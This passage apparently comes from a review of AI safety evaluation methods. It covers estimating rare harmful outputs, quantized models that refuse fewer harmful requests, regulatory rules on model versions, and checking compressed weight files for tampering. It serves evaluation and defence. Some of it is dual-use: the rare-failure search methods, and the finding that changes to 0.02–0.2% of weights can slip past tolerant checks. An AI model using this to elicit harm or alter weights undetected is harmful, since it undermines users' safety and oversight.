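Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries. This chance can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce one. If every query had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in 500,000 queries would be 99.3%. They assume in all their forecasts that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

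Work in 2026 has extended both approaches. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to a model's answers to one fixed query. It draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference. With 500 samples, it can estimate the probability of an answer that occurs around once in 10,000 times, while 500 random samples would have only a 5% chance of including one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead searches through a transformer's internal activations, and stresses that finding one failure doesn't reveal its probability.

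Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only a model's replies, so a tester could use their method on a compressed copy. It works as follows:

1. Draw random numbers and turn them into prompts, using the token representations of a separate model. This defines P exactly.
2. Run the prompts and keep the ones with the most severe results, such as the longest replies.
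3. Generate variations of these prompts, keep only those at least as severe as the current threshold, and repeat with a higher threshold.
4. Multiply the shares that passed each threshold. If a tenth pass each of four thresholds, the final behaviour has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under P.

Eshra and colleagues tested this on ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated the probability of very long replies with as few as 200 evaluations. The results varied considerably with the separate model that defined P, so they warn that these probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

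### Testing the version people use

A well-chosen distribution is of little use if the test runs on a different version of the model from the one people use. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared answer quality with refusals of harmful requests in 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, quality stayed about the same or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. None of the 22 copies at 4 to 8 bits in GGUF, a format often used to run models on personal computers, had this problem.

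Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, found that refusals survived compression in a different set of models, with up to 31 billion weights. The choice of models and formats may explain the disagreement. But stereotypes appeared in about 24% to 27% of answers to open-ended questions across the compression levels. That narrow range suggests that compression made little difference, and Ferrara says that whether it increases bias depends on which model judges the answers. The finding is better evidence that short safety tests miss a common kind of answer than that compression increases bias.

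Ferrara asks that evaluations state the precision of the model tested. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) goes further, because two "4-bit" copies of a model can differ in their calibration data, the layers left unrounded, or the software that runs them. It recommends starting from the tasks the model will perform in production, comparing the copy with the original model on each question, and approving the copy only for the combination of model, software, hardware and tasks that the developer measured.

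Some safeguards also need resetting after compression. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets a confidence threshold below which a model declines to answer, to keep its error risk below 10%. This worked at 16, 8 and 4 bits when the researchers set the threshold separately at each precision. Quantization changes the confidence scores, so a threshold set at full precision may not give the same protection.

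Rules for developers cover compressed versions only indirectly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act is vague about how. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives details for companies that sign it. Its definition of a model includes versions that are "used widely", which would cover a popular 4-bit copy. However, its examples of versions mention fine-tuning, tools and safeguards but not compression.

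The Code requires signatories to describe the model versions they put on the market and how the risks of those versions differ. Evaluations must match the expected context of use and the abilities of relevant attackers, so both deployment traffic and adversarial inputs matter. If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed model. But a developer may not know that compression has had this effect without testing the compressed copy.

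The Code also reduces some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Two of the conditions are that the model scores no higher than the assessed one on simple benchmarks, and that no known difference between them could foreseeably increase the risk materially. Compression usually lowers benchmark scores, so a compressed copy could easily meet the first condition even if it refuses fewer harmful requests. Results like Kadadekar's make it harder to assume that AWQ and GPTQ copies meet the second.

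Developers are starting to specify in their reports which configuration they test. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* system card describes tests of voice models that can pass harder work to other models, "matching the deployment context". That phrase refers to the delegation, not to numerical precision. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 without its surrounding safeguards, which shows more about the model itself but less about what users will experience. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

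A developer who tests the right file still has to show that users receive it. Someone can check that a compressed file came from particular weights by repeating the compression and comparing the results. But *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that different computers can produce slightly different files from the same weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. A check that allows for these differences can miss changes to between 0.02% and 0.2% of the weights in a common 4-bit format, which is 1.6 to 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion. Checking a random sample of the file is weakest when an attacker has changed only a few places, so the paper recommends repeating the whole compression wherever the result is reproducible.
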